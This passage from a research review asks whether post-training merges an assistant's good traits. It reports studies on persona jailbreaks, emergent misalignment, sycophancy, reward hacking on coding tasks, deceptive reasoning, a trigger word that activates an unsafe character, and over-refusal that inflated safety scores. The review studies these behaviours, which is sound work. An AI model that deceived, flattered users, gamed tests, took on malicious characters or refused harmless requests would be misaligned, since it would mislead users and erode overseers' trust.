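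DPO adjusts the habits a model already has, so a correlation between traits that SFT established will tend to survive unless the preference comparisons work against it. A merger that DPO seems to produce may therefore have begun in SFT. Two models can also end with the same leaning but differ in how easily a prompt reverses it. Liu and colleagues told models to ignore earlier instructions and give the opposing group's answer. Among two-stage models that ended up leaning Democratic, this reversed 39 per cent of Democratic answers if SFT had left the model neutral, but only 14 per cent if SFT had already made it lean Democratic.

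The experiment shows many separate answers moving together, but it measures agreement with demographic groups, so it cannot show whether honesty and agreeableness merge. The researchers kept some questions out of the training data, and the models moved towards the favoured group on those too, with most of the change coming as its share rose from 30 to 70 per cent. Models can do this only if they link a group's opinions on different subjects. One of the five paths was SFT alone, so a common dimension of opinion can shift without DPO or reinforcement learning.

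Liu and colleagues also found that leanings pass from one model to another through unrelated data. They had models with opposite leanings answer questions from three benchmarks covering commonsense reasoning, general knowledge and mathematics, then trained smaller models on the answers. In every combination, the smaller models leaned the same way as their teacher models. SFT data written by an existing assistant could therefore transfer a good-assistant factor even if nothing in the data mentions character.

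*Safety Training Persists Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) tests the effect of training order by using DPO to train three models for safety and then for helpfulness. The models kept 94 per cent of their safety gains, or 90 per cent when the helpfulness training was stronger. If helpfulness and safety were one trait, the second stage should have made the models safer. The small loss suggests that the two mildly conflict, and that later training only partly overwrites earlier training.

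### Values and empathy in OLMo

Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, followed Olmo 3 7B through its post-training and found that safety-related values rose during SFT and fell during DPO. Comparing only the base model with the final assistant would have shown just the net change. They also predicted the changes during DPO from the preference data alone, by measuring how far the differences in the model's activations between preferred and rejected answers pointed towards each value. The predicted and actual changes had a rank correlation of 0.741, which is consistent with the covariance rule.

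DPO had a better effect on advice. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, 2026) tested whether assistants comfort people instead of helping them. A user who has just lost a job and has two months of savings might ask what to do first, and a poor reply offers sympathy but leaves out filing for unemployment benefit. Raters ignored the purely supportive sentences in each reply and judged whether a useful answer remained. On 65 scenarios that combined distress with a practical obstacle, OLMo 2 failed 34 (52.3 per cent) after SFT but only 9 (13.8 per cent) after DPO.

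This could be a small example of traits becoming more correlated. If DPO taught the model to be warm and useful in the same answer, the correlation between warmth and usefulness would have risen, as it does when raters penalise imbalance. But the failures would also fall if DPO simply made every reply more practical, with or without warmth. Ariel and Laban's benchmark includes scenarios in which the user wants only comfort, and some finished assistants gave unwanted advice in up to 41.9 per cent of them. If unwanted advice became more common between the SFT and DPO checkpoints, that would favour the explanation that DPO simply made replies more practical.

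### Before post-training

Some relationships between ratings are in place before SFT begins. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2026) compares how models and 72 people rated 270 emotional situations on 17 scales, such as pleasantness and effort. The models separated the 15 emotions more sharply than people did, and their ratings varied less within each emotion. Across six checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, this pattern was already present after midtraining, the last phase of base-model training, and none of the post-training strategies changed it. The ratings concern emotions, not the model's own character, but this result shows why researchers should measure correlations in the base model before attributing them to a later stage.

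Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, studied an earlier stage by changing the pretraining data. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens (pieces of words). They trained one on ordinary web text, one on text with most discussion of AI filtered out, and two on ordinary text plus about 1 per cent synthetic documents. These documents described AI systems in high-stakes situations, behaving badly in one model's data and well in the other's. The table shows how often each base model, in the role of an AI assistant, chose the worse of two actions.

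| Pretraining data | Questions with matching synthetic documents | Questions without them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The models' behaviour therefore changed a great deal without any preference optimisation, and the difference persisted after it. After identical SFT and DPO, and with a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model pretrained on text about well-behaved AI chose the worse action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. Pretraining data can thus make finished assistants behave differently even when their preference training is the same.

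Tice and colleagues also gave the base models a personality test of about 8,000 multiple-choice questions on the Big Five and three "dark" traits (Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy). One question is whether it is acceptable to destroy someone's business as revenge. According to the text, training on the documents about well-behaved AI lowered Machiavellianism and psychopathy, but according to a figure caption, a model trained on documents about badly behaved AI had the lowest scores. The Big Five scores barely differed between the models.

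So several undesirable traits may have moved together, but agreeableness and conscientiousness did not. If the base models had a single dimension of good character, the drop in bad choices from 45 to 9 per cent should have shifted those scores too. Tice and colleagues also tried adding fiction about kind and loyal AI companions during midtraining, but this improved the models' high-stakes choices much less than adding documents about such choices did. They suggest that too much of the stories' text was plot, or that models of this size could not generalise from low-stakes kindness to high-stakes decisions.

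## Looking for an assistant direction inside the network

Tice and colleagues' results suggest that part of an assistant's character forms before post-training. Researchers can also look for that character inside the network. For every token a language model processes, each layer computes a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. A direction is a fixed set of weights on these numbers. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how far the activations lie in that direction. If post-training creates a good-assistant dimension, it might appear as a direction that separates the assistant from the other characters the model can play.

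### Extracting the assistant axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, searched for this direction in three assistants: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They used another language model to list 275 roles, such as consultant, editor and ghost, and to write five system prompts for each. Under every prompt, each assistant answered 240 questions, including one about how it views people who take credit for others' work. This gave 1,200 answers per role for each assistant.

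A judge model discarded answers that did not play the role. It sorted the rest into full role-play, where the tested model fully became the character, and partial role-play, where it still presented itself as an AI. For each role, Lu and colleagues averaged the activations over all the tokens of the answers in each category to get a vector. A role could therefore have up to two vectors, and each model had between 377 and 463 in total.

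Lu and colleagues then subtracted the average vector and ran a principal component analysis. It took 4 components to account for 70 per cent of the variance between roles in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. These components accounted for only 19.4 to 33.6 per cent of the variance in activations across 18,777 answers to real chat requests. The researchers think the rest reflects the content and syntax of the answers.

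In all three models, the first component had roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant at one end and bards, ghosts and tricksters at the other. The ordinary assistant, with no role to play, was only 3 per cent of the full range from the evaluator end. On the other leading components, it was near the middle. Lu and colleagues therefore defined the assistant axis as the ordinary assistant's average activations minus the average for all fully played roles. At the middle layer of each model, the cosine between this axis and the first component was above 0.71, where 1 means identical directions, 0 means directions at right angles and −1 means opposite directions.

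To test whether the axis affects behaviour, the researchers added a multiple of it to the activations while the models were writing. Pushing a model away from the assistant end made it more likely to stop describing itself as an AI. Qwen, playing an economist, wrote that it had been born in São Paulo. Stronger pushes often produced mystical, theatrical prose. Pushing towards the assistant end made models more resistant to jailbreaks that assign a harmful character, which worked 65.3 to 88.5 per cent of the time without this steering. In Qwen and Llama, preventing the activations from falling below a typical level on the axis cut harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent without lowering performance on four capability tests.

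The axis measures closeness to the assistant, not goodness. Models playing angels and demons were about equally far from the assistant, but those playing demons gave more harmful answers. Across roles, a model's position on the axis correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with how often it then complied with a harmful request, so position accounted for 15 to 27 per cent of the variance in compliance.

Lu and colleagues also repeated the analysis with 240 traits instead of roles, which is closer to a test for a good-assistant factor. The first component had traits such as conscientious, methodical and calm at one end and flippant, mercurial and bitter at the other. But "empathetic" was among the five traits nearest one end of the third component in every model, so warmth lies partly on a separate dimension.

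The method could also create some of this common dimension. Each trait vector is the average activation under prompts that encourage the trait minus the average under prompts that discourage it. Prompts that encourage bitterness move the model away from its usual manner, and so do prompts that discourage calmness. Vectors for desirable traits will therefore tend to point towards the ordinary assistant, even if the traits have nothing else in common. If this shared part were as large as the part specific to each trait, two such vectors would have a cosine similarity of 0.5.

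### Testing the base model

To check whether the dimensions existed before post-training, Lu and colleagues ran the base version of Gemma 2 27B on the answers that the instruction-tuned version had written, then repeated the analysis. The base model's first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with the instruction-tuned model's. For every role, the two models' vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.99. Lu and colleagues conclude that the dimensions probably come from the pretraining data.

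This evidence is weaker than it looks, because both models processed the same text. A pirate and a consultant use different words, and a good text predictor will register the difference even in text it didn't write. The result shows that the base model distinguishes these characters in much the same way as the assistant does, but not that characters the base model writes itself differ mainly along the same axis.

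If Lu and colleagues calculated the cosines before subtracting the average vector, activity common to all roles may also help explain why they are above 0.99. When the common part of each vector is ten times as long as the part specific to a role, two vectors have a cosine of 0.99 even if their role-specific parts are at right angles.

Role-play text may also contain traces of the assistant. *Many Are My Names* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many separate features, to compare an assistant's ordinary answers, its role-play and the characters in stories it writes. Features linked to the assistant's traits and identity stayed active during role-play but were absent from the story characters. This held for a Gemma model and Llama 3.1 8B. When Gemma plays a ghost, its answers may therefore still be partly an assistant's, and the base model would detect this in the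 text.

A cleaner test would have the base model write its own characters, perhaps by continuing stories or character descriptions. Both versions of Gemma would then process three sets of text, one each by the base model, the assistant and people. If the components matched only on the assistant's text, that text would be the likely cause of the match. If they matched on all three, the base model would be the better explanation.

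Lu and colleagues' steering experiment on base models avoids part of the problem because the base models wrote the text. They took the axis from the assistants and added it to the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B while these completed openings such as "My job is to". Steering towards the assistant end produced more therapists and consultants, fewer people with a religious purpose, and more characters who described themselves as friendly, kind or helpful. But Gemma's characters became less outgoing as well as less anxious, and Llama's became less creative and curious. A general factor like the one proposed for human personality would raise extraversion and openness along with agreeableness. The characters that the axis produces in base models look more like sober helping professionals than people with every desirable trait.

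### Persona directions across pretraining

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted directions from text that base models wrote themselves. They studied four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) at 17 checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo 3 7B. The prompts described a character, Alex, and asked what Alex would do, for instance with a neighbour's lost wallet. A judge model selected coherent continuations that expressed the trait or its opposite. The persona vector was the difference between the average activations of these two groups.

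Usable vectors appeared after only 0.22 per cent of pretraining. They may have formed earlier, since the method works only once a model can write coherent text. The evil vector had reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while the humorous one still barely worked at the end of pretraining.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues then added vectors from the base model to the activations of the SFT, DPO and final checkpoints, and the vectors still produced the traits. SFT reduced the effect only for impoliteness, and the effects for evil and sycophancy dropped at DPO. Later reinforcement learning changed little. They conclude that pretraining sets the persona and post-training "only tunes its volume".

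Early vectors worked on later models even though the direction changed a good deal. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a cosine similarity near zero, so the early and late vectors are clearly related. Still, about 91 per cent of the early vector's squared length lies in directions orthogonal to the late vector.

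The main findings also held in Apertus 8B, except that evil vectors from before 13 trillion tokens of training had almost no effect on the finished assistant.

These results show how easily researchers can bring out one trait at a time, so they are better evidence about trait levels than about correlations between traits. The study's one hint about correlations is that the evil and impolite vectors moved in parallel during pretraining when plotted in two dimensions. If the network represents the two traits partly together, it began doing so before it was trained on any preference data.

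### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic offer a general account that fits these findings. They propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. In their account, training on an example makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer. If raters prefer the courteous letter to the landlord, training favours courteous characters, who in human writing may also tend to be honest.

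Suppose post-training only selects among characters the base model can already play. In an invented example, 40 per cent of these characters are both courteous and honest, 40 per cent are neither, 10 per cent are only courteous and 10 per cent are only honest. The two traits correlate at 0.6. If post-training raises the share of courteous characters from 50 to 90 per cent, the share of honest ones rises from 50 to 74 per cent, although nobody rewarded honesty. But the correlation falls to 0.41, because courtesy varies less when most characters are courteous. Selection can therefore make several good traits more common while making them less correlated.

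Marks and colleagues support their account with evidence that models reuse internal features from pretraining. In one study they cite, under 1 per cent of features were specific to the post-trained model. They warn that inherited features may be easier for current methods to interpret, which would make reuse look more common than it is.

An experiment by Marks and colleagues shows that post-training can affect text outside the Assistant's turns. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user flipping a coin, where heads meant a probability problem and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water. The model completed the message with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 versions of the test, the base model typically gave the two outcomes about even odds. The Assistant's preferences may influence how the model writes other characters, or the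 network as a whole may have acquired them. Marks and colleagues do not claim to know how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant explains.

In the public discussion that followed, one critic objected that the account could explain opposite results equally well. Models trained to write insecure code sometimes become malicious in general, which Marks and colleagues explain by saying that the training selects a malicious character. The critic argued that if the models had stayed harmless, the same theory could have explained that by assuming most insecure code comes from careless programmers. Marks answered that the training examples contain security holes inserted for no apparent reason, which looks like malice. He also pointed to models that, after training on outdated bird names, began to answer as if they lived in the nineteenth century. The critic conceded that the bird names were harder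 to explain away but still wanted predictions made in advance.

Another participant argued that extensive reinforcement learning could change the Assistant so much that it no longer resembled any character in the pretraining data. Marks and colleagues also expect longer post-training to give models more opportunity to learn behaviour that does not come from a simulated character.

The first objection matters for the good-assistant factor because the persona selection model can explain almost any bundle of traits that a researcher believes human writing contains. To make the persona selection model testable, researchers could measure which traits occur together in a base model's characters, predict which other traits will strengthen when training rewards only one, and then run the training to check.

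### Directions and correlations

Even a strong assistant axis would not show that trait scores correlate. Let u and w be the directions for honesty and agreeableness, each of length 1. An answer with activations h scores u·h on honesty and w·h on agreeableness. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations across a set of answers, the correlation between the two scores is

r = uᵀΣw / √(uᵀΣu × wᵀΣw).

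The cosine between the directions is u·w. It is guaranteed to equal the correlation between the trait scores only if the activations vary independently and by the same amount in every dimension. Suppose the honesty and agreeableness directions are at right angles, so their cosine is 0, but some feature of the prompts raises or lowers activity along both together. If activity along the two directions correlates at 0.8, the trait scores also correlate at 0.8.

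Scores along two directions can also be nearly uncorrelated when the directions themselves are similar. For example, u = (1, 0) and w = (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine of 0.6. If the two dimensions are uncorrelated across answers, with variances of 0.01 and 1, the scores along u and w correlate at only 0.07. This could happen in a finished assistant if post-training kept all its answers at nearly the same point on a shared axis, though comparing the assistant with ghosts and bards would still reveal the axis.

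Lu and colleagues use role vectors to compare characters within one model, whereas Petrova and Burden use correlations to compare finished models. A trait direction also does not necessarily predict behaviour.

The choice of measure matters in practice. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise truth in different kinds of statement, such as facts, logical inferences and claims about fictional worlds, and tested each probe on the other kinds. Plain cosines between the probes explained 56 per cent of the variance in how well they transferred. Cosines weighted by the covariance of the test data, which have the same form as the correlation above, explained 98 per cent.

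### Angles between traits

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, found a pattern in finished assistants that resembles a good-assistant factor. They extracted directions for seven traits in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The directions for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness and corrigibility had positive cosines with one another, as did those for sycophancy, power-seeking and confidence. Cosines between the two groups were negative, from −0.20 to −0.45.

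The prompts may have contributed to this pattern. For harmlessness, Nghiem and colleagues contrasted prompts such as "You are a safe, responsible AI" with prompts such as "You have no safety constraints". If the model represents several of the contrasts as a good AI versus a bad one, the directions from those contrasts will all partly reflect that general difference, much like the halo effect in human ratings. The study also didn't include base models, so it can't show when the pattern arose.

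Ying and colleagues compared base models with their assistants and found that two forms of honesty were less closely related in the assistants. They tested whether probes trained on ordinary true and false statements could recognise sycophantic lies, in which a model abandoned its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the base versions of two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, the probes had a 74 per cent chance of ranking a random lie and a random honest answer in the right order, where guessing would give 50 per cent. In the assistants, the figure fell to 59 per cent for the smaller model and 62 per cent for the larger one. Qwen models gave similar results.

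If post-training had merged honest conduct into one dimension, the probes should have worked better on the assistants, but they worked worse. If each version was tested on its own sycophantic answers, differences between those answers could explain part of the drop. The rest could come from SFT, preference optimisation or both.

The cosine between two trait directions depends on the layer, so a single value is not very informative. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical in the early layers of several assistants, with a cosine of about 0.99, but the cosine dropped below 0.2 in the middle layers. The direction for sycophantic praise was nearly at right angles to both throughout.

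The extraction method also matters. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found little overlap between Big Five directions fitted by regression, and these were almost at right angles to the directions that captured the most variance in the same activations. But *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) found overlaps between some of the Big Five, including agreeableness and openness. Forcing the directions to be independent made steering much less effective, so the shared part seems to contribute to steering.

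Studies also disagree about how sycophancy and honesty are related. Nghiem and colleagues' directions for the two point away from each other. In preliminary results from small assistants, *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025) found that sycophancy aligned most with extraversion but also noticeably with honesty-humility, a trait from another personality model. The paper attributes this to the modesty included in honesty-humility, which may encourage a model to defer to the user. Directions labelled "honesty" can therefore measure different things.

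None of these studies compares the directions for helpfulness, honesty and agreeableness in a base model with those in the assistant trained from it. OLMo's checkpoints would allow that comparison at each training stage. Researchers would run every checkpoint on the same answers, written by several models and by people, and calculate covariance-weighted correlations between the traits at several layers.

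## Training one trait and watching the others

A training experiment tests the merger claim more directly than correlations or internal directions do, because the researcher changes one trait and measures the others. If honesty, fairness and harmlessness formed one dimension, training for any of them would raise the rest. Such a rise would not prove a merger, since training also raises an unrewarded trait that correlates with the reward in the starting model's answers. Cases where a desirable trait stays the same or falls are more informative, as are those where researchers change only the reward.

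### Rewarding fifteen good traits

In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI ran reinforcement learning on a mixture of 95 per cent standard training data and 5 per cent synthetic conversations. Each conversation was written to test one of fifteen "beneficial traits" in one of twelve domains, such as health, law or engineering. The traits include truthfulness, corrigibility, fairness and planning for what could go wrong.

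Each conversation had its own criteria for a good answer. In one, a user wants brighter lights on 620 warehouse robots before an important visit in 50 minutes. The change would take a firmware update, and most of the robots are busy. The criteria favour a workaround without new firmware, or else an update of a few idle robots with clear conditions for stopping.

The baseline model had the same starting point and amount of computation but trained only on standard data. On new conversations testing seven of the traits, the baseline averaged 0.406 and the trait-trained model averaged 0.607, scoring higher on all seven. The researchers then ran 53 evaluations built independently by others, covering deception, reward hacking, safety and health. The trait-trained model did better on 44, and the average gain over all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for multiple comparisons, 30 gains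 and 3 losses were statistically significant.

In another run, the 5 per cent contained only health conversations that rewarded beneficial behaviour. This model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, by 11.3 points on average. The table shows four of these evaluations.

| Evaluation (higher is better) | Baseline | Health-only training |
|---|---|---|
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 |
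| Not deceiving in the written reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.940 | 0.983 |
| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 |

The last difference could be due to chance (p = 0.27), but the other three were statistically significant. Transfer also worked in the opposite direction. A model trained on trait conversations from every domain except health and science improved on health evaluations.

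These results show good conduct spreading between domains. They are weaker evidence that it spreads between traits, because the main run rewarded all fifteen traits at once and the health run rewarded beneficial behaviour in general. Rewarding only truthfulness and then measuring fairness would come closer to testing whether training merges the traits.

Some of the gain also came from refusing more. On the alignment evaluations, the trait-trained model refused 23.9 per cent of the time and the baseline 13.2 per cent. In everyday conversations, refusals rose from 1.5 to 2.7 per cent. When Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only the cases that neither model had refused, the trait-trained model still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations, with an average gain of 0.110.

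The average gain was 0.199 on the seven of those 20 evaluations that measure the trained traits, and only 0.061 on the other 13. The differences were −0.003 for deception in written reasoning, +0.011 for deception about images and other media, and +0.002 for scheming. On those tests the model seems to have improved mainly by declining to answer.

The paper's error bars cover variation between test questions, so they do not show how much two identical training runs would differ. The trait-trained model also scored higher on a software engineering benchmark (0.305 against 0.234). Either trait training helps with programming, or the two runs differed in some way unrelated to character.

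### The same conversations with a generic reward

Jagadeesh and colleagues tested whether the conversations or the reward caused the gains by training another model on the same 5 per cent of conversations, this time rewarding general helpfulness and instruction-following. This model was not significantly better than the baseline on any of ten representative evaluations of alignment, health and mental health. The trait reward had produced significant gains on seven of them.

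This counts against the strong form of the merger claim, in which any single score for being a good assistant raises the good traits together. A reward for general helpfulness is close to such a score, yet it did not make the model measurably more honest or safer. The trait reward also gave each answer a single number, but the two rewards differed in which answers scored well.

The result is weaker evidence against a milder version of the claim. The researchers wrote conversations in which good behaviour takes more than generic helpfulness. Helpfulness and the other traits should covary weakly there, so the covariance rule predicts little movement. On ordinary requests, where helpful answers are usually accurate too, the same reward might raise both. The other 95 per cent of training may also have rewarded helpfulness already, so a little more would have had little effect. The experiment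 could also have missed a small real gain. It measured only trait levels, so it does not show whether either reward changed the correlations between traits.

### Bad training that spreads

Misconduct can also spread from narrow training, as in the models mentioned earlier that turned malicious after training on insecure code. Betley and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. Jagadeesh and colleagues reproduced it by fine-tuning two models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. One had already gone through beneficial-trait training, and the other had gone through no reinforcement learning. The table shows how much each model's scores changed.

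| Evaluation | No reinforcement learning | Beneficial-trait training |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | −0.35 | −0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | −0.30 | −0.21 |
| Following OpenAI's behaviour rules | −0.27 | −0.16 |
| General misalignment | −0.36 | −0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | −0.46 | −0.07 |

The model without reinforcement learning was damaged about as much outside medicine as within it. The trait-trained model became worse at medical advice but changed much less elsewhere. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that any extensive reinforcement learning might have given the same protection, because the comparison model had no reinforcement learning at all.

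*Context Awareness*, a LessWrong post, gives a reason to take that possibility seriously. The experiment took eleven versions of Qwen 2.5 7B, each trained to have a different character, and fine-tuned them on data known to cause emergent misalignment. All eleven gave fewer seriously misaligned answers than the model without character training, even those whose characters had no obvious bearing on safety. The pattern mostly held for Llama 3.1 8B, though a sarcastic character made that model much more vulnerable. So resistance to bad training does not require good traits in particular.

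The initial misconduct need not be malicious either. In *Persona Vectors*, training on mistaken answers to mathematics questions brought out evil, sycophantic and fabricated responses together. That result is consistent with a single bad dimension, but personality tests fit one only partly. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a model that takes on an unsafe character when its system prompt contains an invented word. With the word present, Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy rose from low scores to near the top of the scale. Agreeableness and conscientiousness fell and neuroticism rose, as a general factor would predict. But extraversion also rose, whereas in people the general factor puts high extraversion at the desirable end.

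How far misconduct spreads also depends on the training method. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (2025) tested low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on to the network, called an adapter, instead of changing all its weights. The rank sets how complex the adapter's changes can be. Across ranks from 2 to 512, misalignment peaked at about 50. The proposed explanation is that a constrained adapter can most easily produce insecure code by making the whole model behave badly. If so, traits that seem linked under one training method may vary separately under another.

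### Features that hold misalignment back

Emergent misalignment weakens a model's internal features associated with the ordinary assistant. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025), by Tom Dupré la Tour, measured this in GPT-4o. He used a sparse autoencoder with about two million features, trained on activations from a middle layer of the GPT-4o base model. He recorded each feature's activity before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, then examined the 1,000 features whose activity had fallen most.

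Adding one of these features back to a misaligned model's activations tests whether its loss contributed to the misconduct, and several features restored good behaviour. The ten strongest included features for explanatory writing, answers in question-and-answer text, and practical or supportive advice, but also for sad news and official quotations. The feature whose activation had fallen most was also the best at restoring good behaviour, and strengthening it brought both misaligned and incoherent answers below 1 per cent in every misaligned model. All the other features that restored good behaviour made answers less coherent.

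Several observations link this feature to the assistant character. In chats, it is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's reply. On web pages, it activates on instructional, explanatory text. Strengthening it made answers clear, neutral and practical, while weakening it made them creative, abstract and whimsical. These two styles closely resemble the two ends of the assistant axis.

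Weakening many of the best restoring features in the original, well-behaved model did little to make it misaligned. For the features of misaligned characters, strengthening them increased misalignment and weakening them reduced it. OpenAI therefore describes the assistant features as protective and the misaligned ones as drivers. If a single dimension ran from good assistant to malicious character, weakening the good end should have produced malice, so at least two mechanisms seem to be involved.

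Because the autoencoder learned its features from the base model, the protective features correspond to patterns that existed before post-training. The autoencoder would have missed any feature that post-training created, so the experiment cannot show how much of the assistant is new.

### Warmth that costs accuracy

Some desirable traits move in opposite directions during training. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote chatbots' answers from real conversations with people to be warmer, aiming to keep the content the same. They used SFT to train five assistants on the rewritten answers: three open models from Meta and Alibaba, one model from Mistral, and GPT-4o. They then asked the original and warm versions of each model questions with checkable answers.

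Warm models made more mistakes on all four sets of questions.

| Questions | Increase in error rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 |
| General knowledge | 4.9 |

In a regression that controlled for the model and the set of questions, warm models' error rates were 7.43 percentage points higher on average than the originals'. The paper's abstract, however, gives an increase of 10 to 30 points. The gap was 11 points when a user stated a false belief, such as that the capital of France is London, and 11.9 points when a user expressed sadness.

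To check whether fine-tuning itself caused the rise in errors, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same answers. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the originals'. The warm models wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced their average increase in error rate only to 6.99 points. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before. Warmth rose, accuracy fell, and refusal hardly changed, although people would want all three in a good assistant.

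The training used no preference comparisons, so this trade-off can arise without a preference signal. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that it comes from human writing, where warm language often goes with avoiding contradiction. A preference signal that rewards warmth could still strengthen the trade-off.

Instructing a model to be agreeable has a similar effect. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026), models played characters with different levels of agreeableness and answered prompts about opinions. Within a model, more agreeable characters were more sycophantic. But models were generally less sycophantic when playing a character than when playing none, except for Gemma 3 1B. The link between agreeableness and sycophancy across characters therefore does not predict how a model's sycophancy changes when it starts playing a character.

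### Rewards that teach agreement

Anthropic notes in its summary of persona vectors that training on human feedback can make models more sycophantic, which fits Shapira and colleagues' results on selection by reward. But a model's tendency to agree with users can spread even when the reward depends only on truth.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, showed this with multiple-choice arithmetic. Each training prompt included a suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. They varied how often the suggestion was right, from 10 to 90 per cent. The model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, is small enough that it may follow the suggestion instead of doing the arithmetic.

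Suppose the model cannot do a sum with four answer options. If suggestions are right half the time, following one earns the reward with probability 0.5, and picking any other option earns it with probability 0.5 / 3 = 0.17. Following the suggestion is the better choice whenever suggestions are right more than a quarter of the time. If they are right only 10 per cent of the time, each of the other options is a better choice, with a 30 per cent chance of being right.

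Soubki and colleagues measured sycophancy by comparing how often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the prompt suggested it with how often it chose that answer when the prompt suggested a different wrong one. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test.

Their prediction of the change came from the Price equation, here applied to one training step at a time. If ω is the factor by which a step multiplies an answer's probability, and s is the answer's trait score, the change in the average trait is

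ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs].

The first term measures the effect of answers becoming more or less common. The second measures the effect of changes in the score of the same answer, and it is zero for a trait that depends only on the text, such as following a suggestion. The sum of the first term over 100 training steps closely matched the measured rise in sycophancy. This supports the covariance rule in actual training, where answers change at every step. It also shows that the direction of a side effect can depend on the training questions, because rewarding correct answers encourages agreement when suggestions are usually right and discourages it when they are usually wrong.

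### Side effects of character training

Character training comes closest to a full test, because researchers can train for one trait at a time and score all the others. *Side Effects of Character Training*, an anonymous paper listed for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, did this with Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and eleven characters, including good, loving, humorous, sycophantic, sarcastic and misaligned. A constitution, or written list of principles, defined each character. A stronger model followed the constitution to write the preferred answers, the unmodified Qwen model wrote the rejected ones, and the Qwen model was then trained on the pairs with DPO.

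The scores came from the method in *EigenBench* (2025). Models answer moral dilemmas, and other models in the group judge which answer fits a constitution better. The method gives more weight to judges whose own answers score well, then converts the results into Elo scores. A 400-point lead means the underlying score is ten times as high, so a 156-point lead means it is about 2.5 times as high.

Training for a character raised the model's score for that character by an average of 156 points over the starting model. The largest gains were 241 for sycophancy, 226 for humour and 223 for a mathematical character. Training for goodness raised its score by only 15 points, and training for any of the other ten characters, even the loving one, lowered it. Training for goodness also made the model less loving. The goodness constitution includes directness, honesty and disagreement with unethical views,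 so the conflict between goodness and lovingness resembles the one between accuracy and warmth.

Other traits moved together unexpectedly. The sarcastic model scored 140 points above the starting model on misalignment, more than the 115 gained by the model trained to be misaligned. The misaligned model also gained 52 points on sarcasm. On the misalignment test, the sarcastic model's answers included mock enthusiasm for hiding an AI system's powers from city officials, which a judge could easily read as approval.

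This coupling disappeared when the researchers put the constitution in the prompt instead of training on it. Prompting also affected goodness differently. Several prompts raised it, even the misaligned one, because the model's refusals to follow that prompt counted as good conduct. Traits can therefore go together in one way when a model plays different characters on request and in another way when training changes the model.

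The scoring method assumes that models that fit a constitution well also judge it well, and the paper questions this for the misaligned character. The starting model was a finished assistant that already scored well on goodness, so almost any further change could have lowered that score. A base model would be a better starting point for testing how traits become linked.

The LessWrong post *Persona Cartography* describes training adapters to raise or lower each of the Big Five personality traits in several assistants. Each of the ten adapters changed its target trait the most, but none changed that trait alone. Some of this separation was by design, because the constitutions included an instruction not to vary the other four traits.

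Lowering agreeableness made Llama 3.1 8B more willing to carry out harmful requests. Raising it reduced successful jailbreaks but made the model refuse more harmless requests. Adding a conscientiousness adapter largely removed these extra refusals. A control adapter, trained to leave all five traits unchanged, raised the rate of false apologies almost as much as the agreeableness adapter did. The training procedure itself therefore changes traits, and without such a control, researchers could mistake this effect for a link between traits.

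The same project also looked for dimensions without choosing the traits beforehand. It collected 2,500 conversations between Llama 3.1 8B and simulated users and gave the model a 72-question test after each one. Factor analysis found four factors: tone, initiative, didacticism and epistemic caution. These describe how one assistant's manner varies between conversations, and none is a general factor of good conduct.

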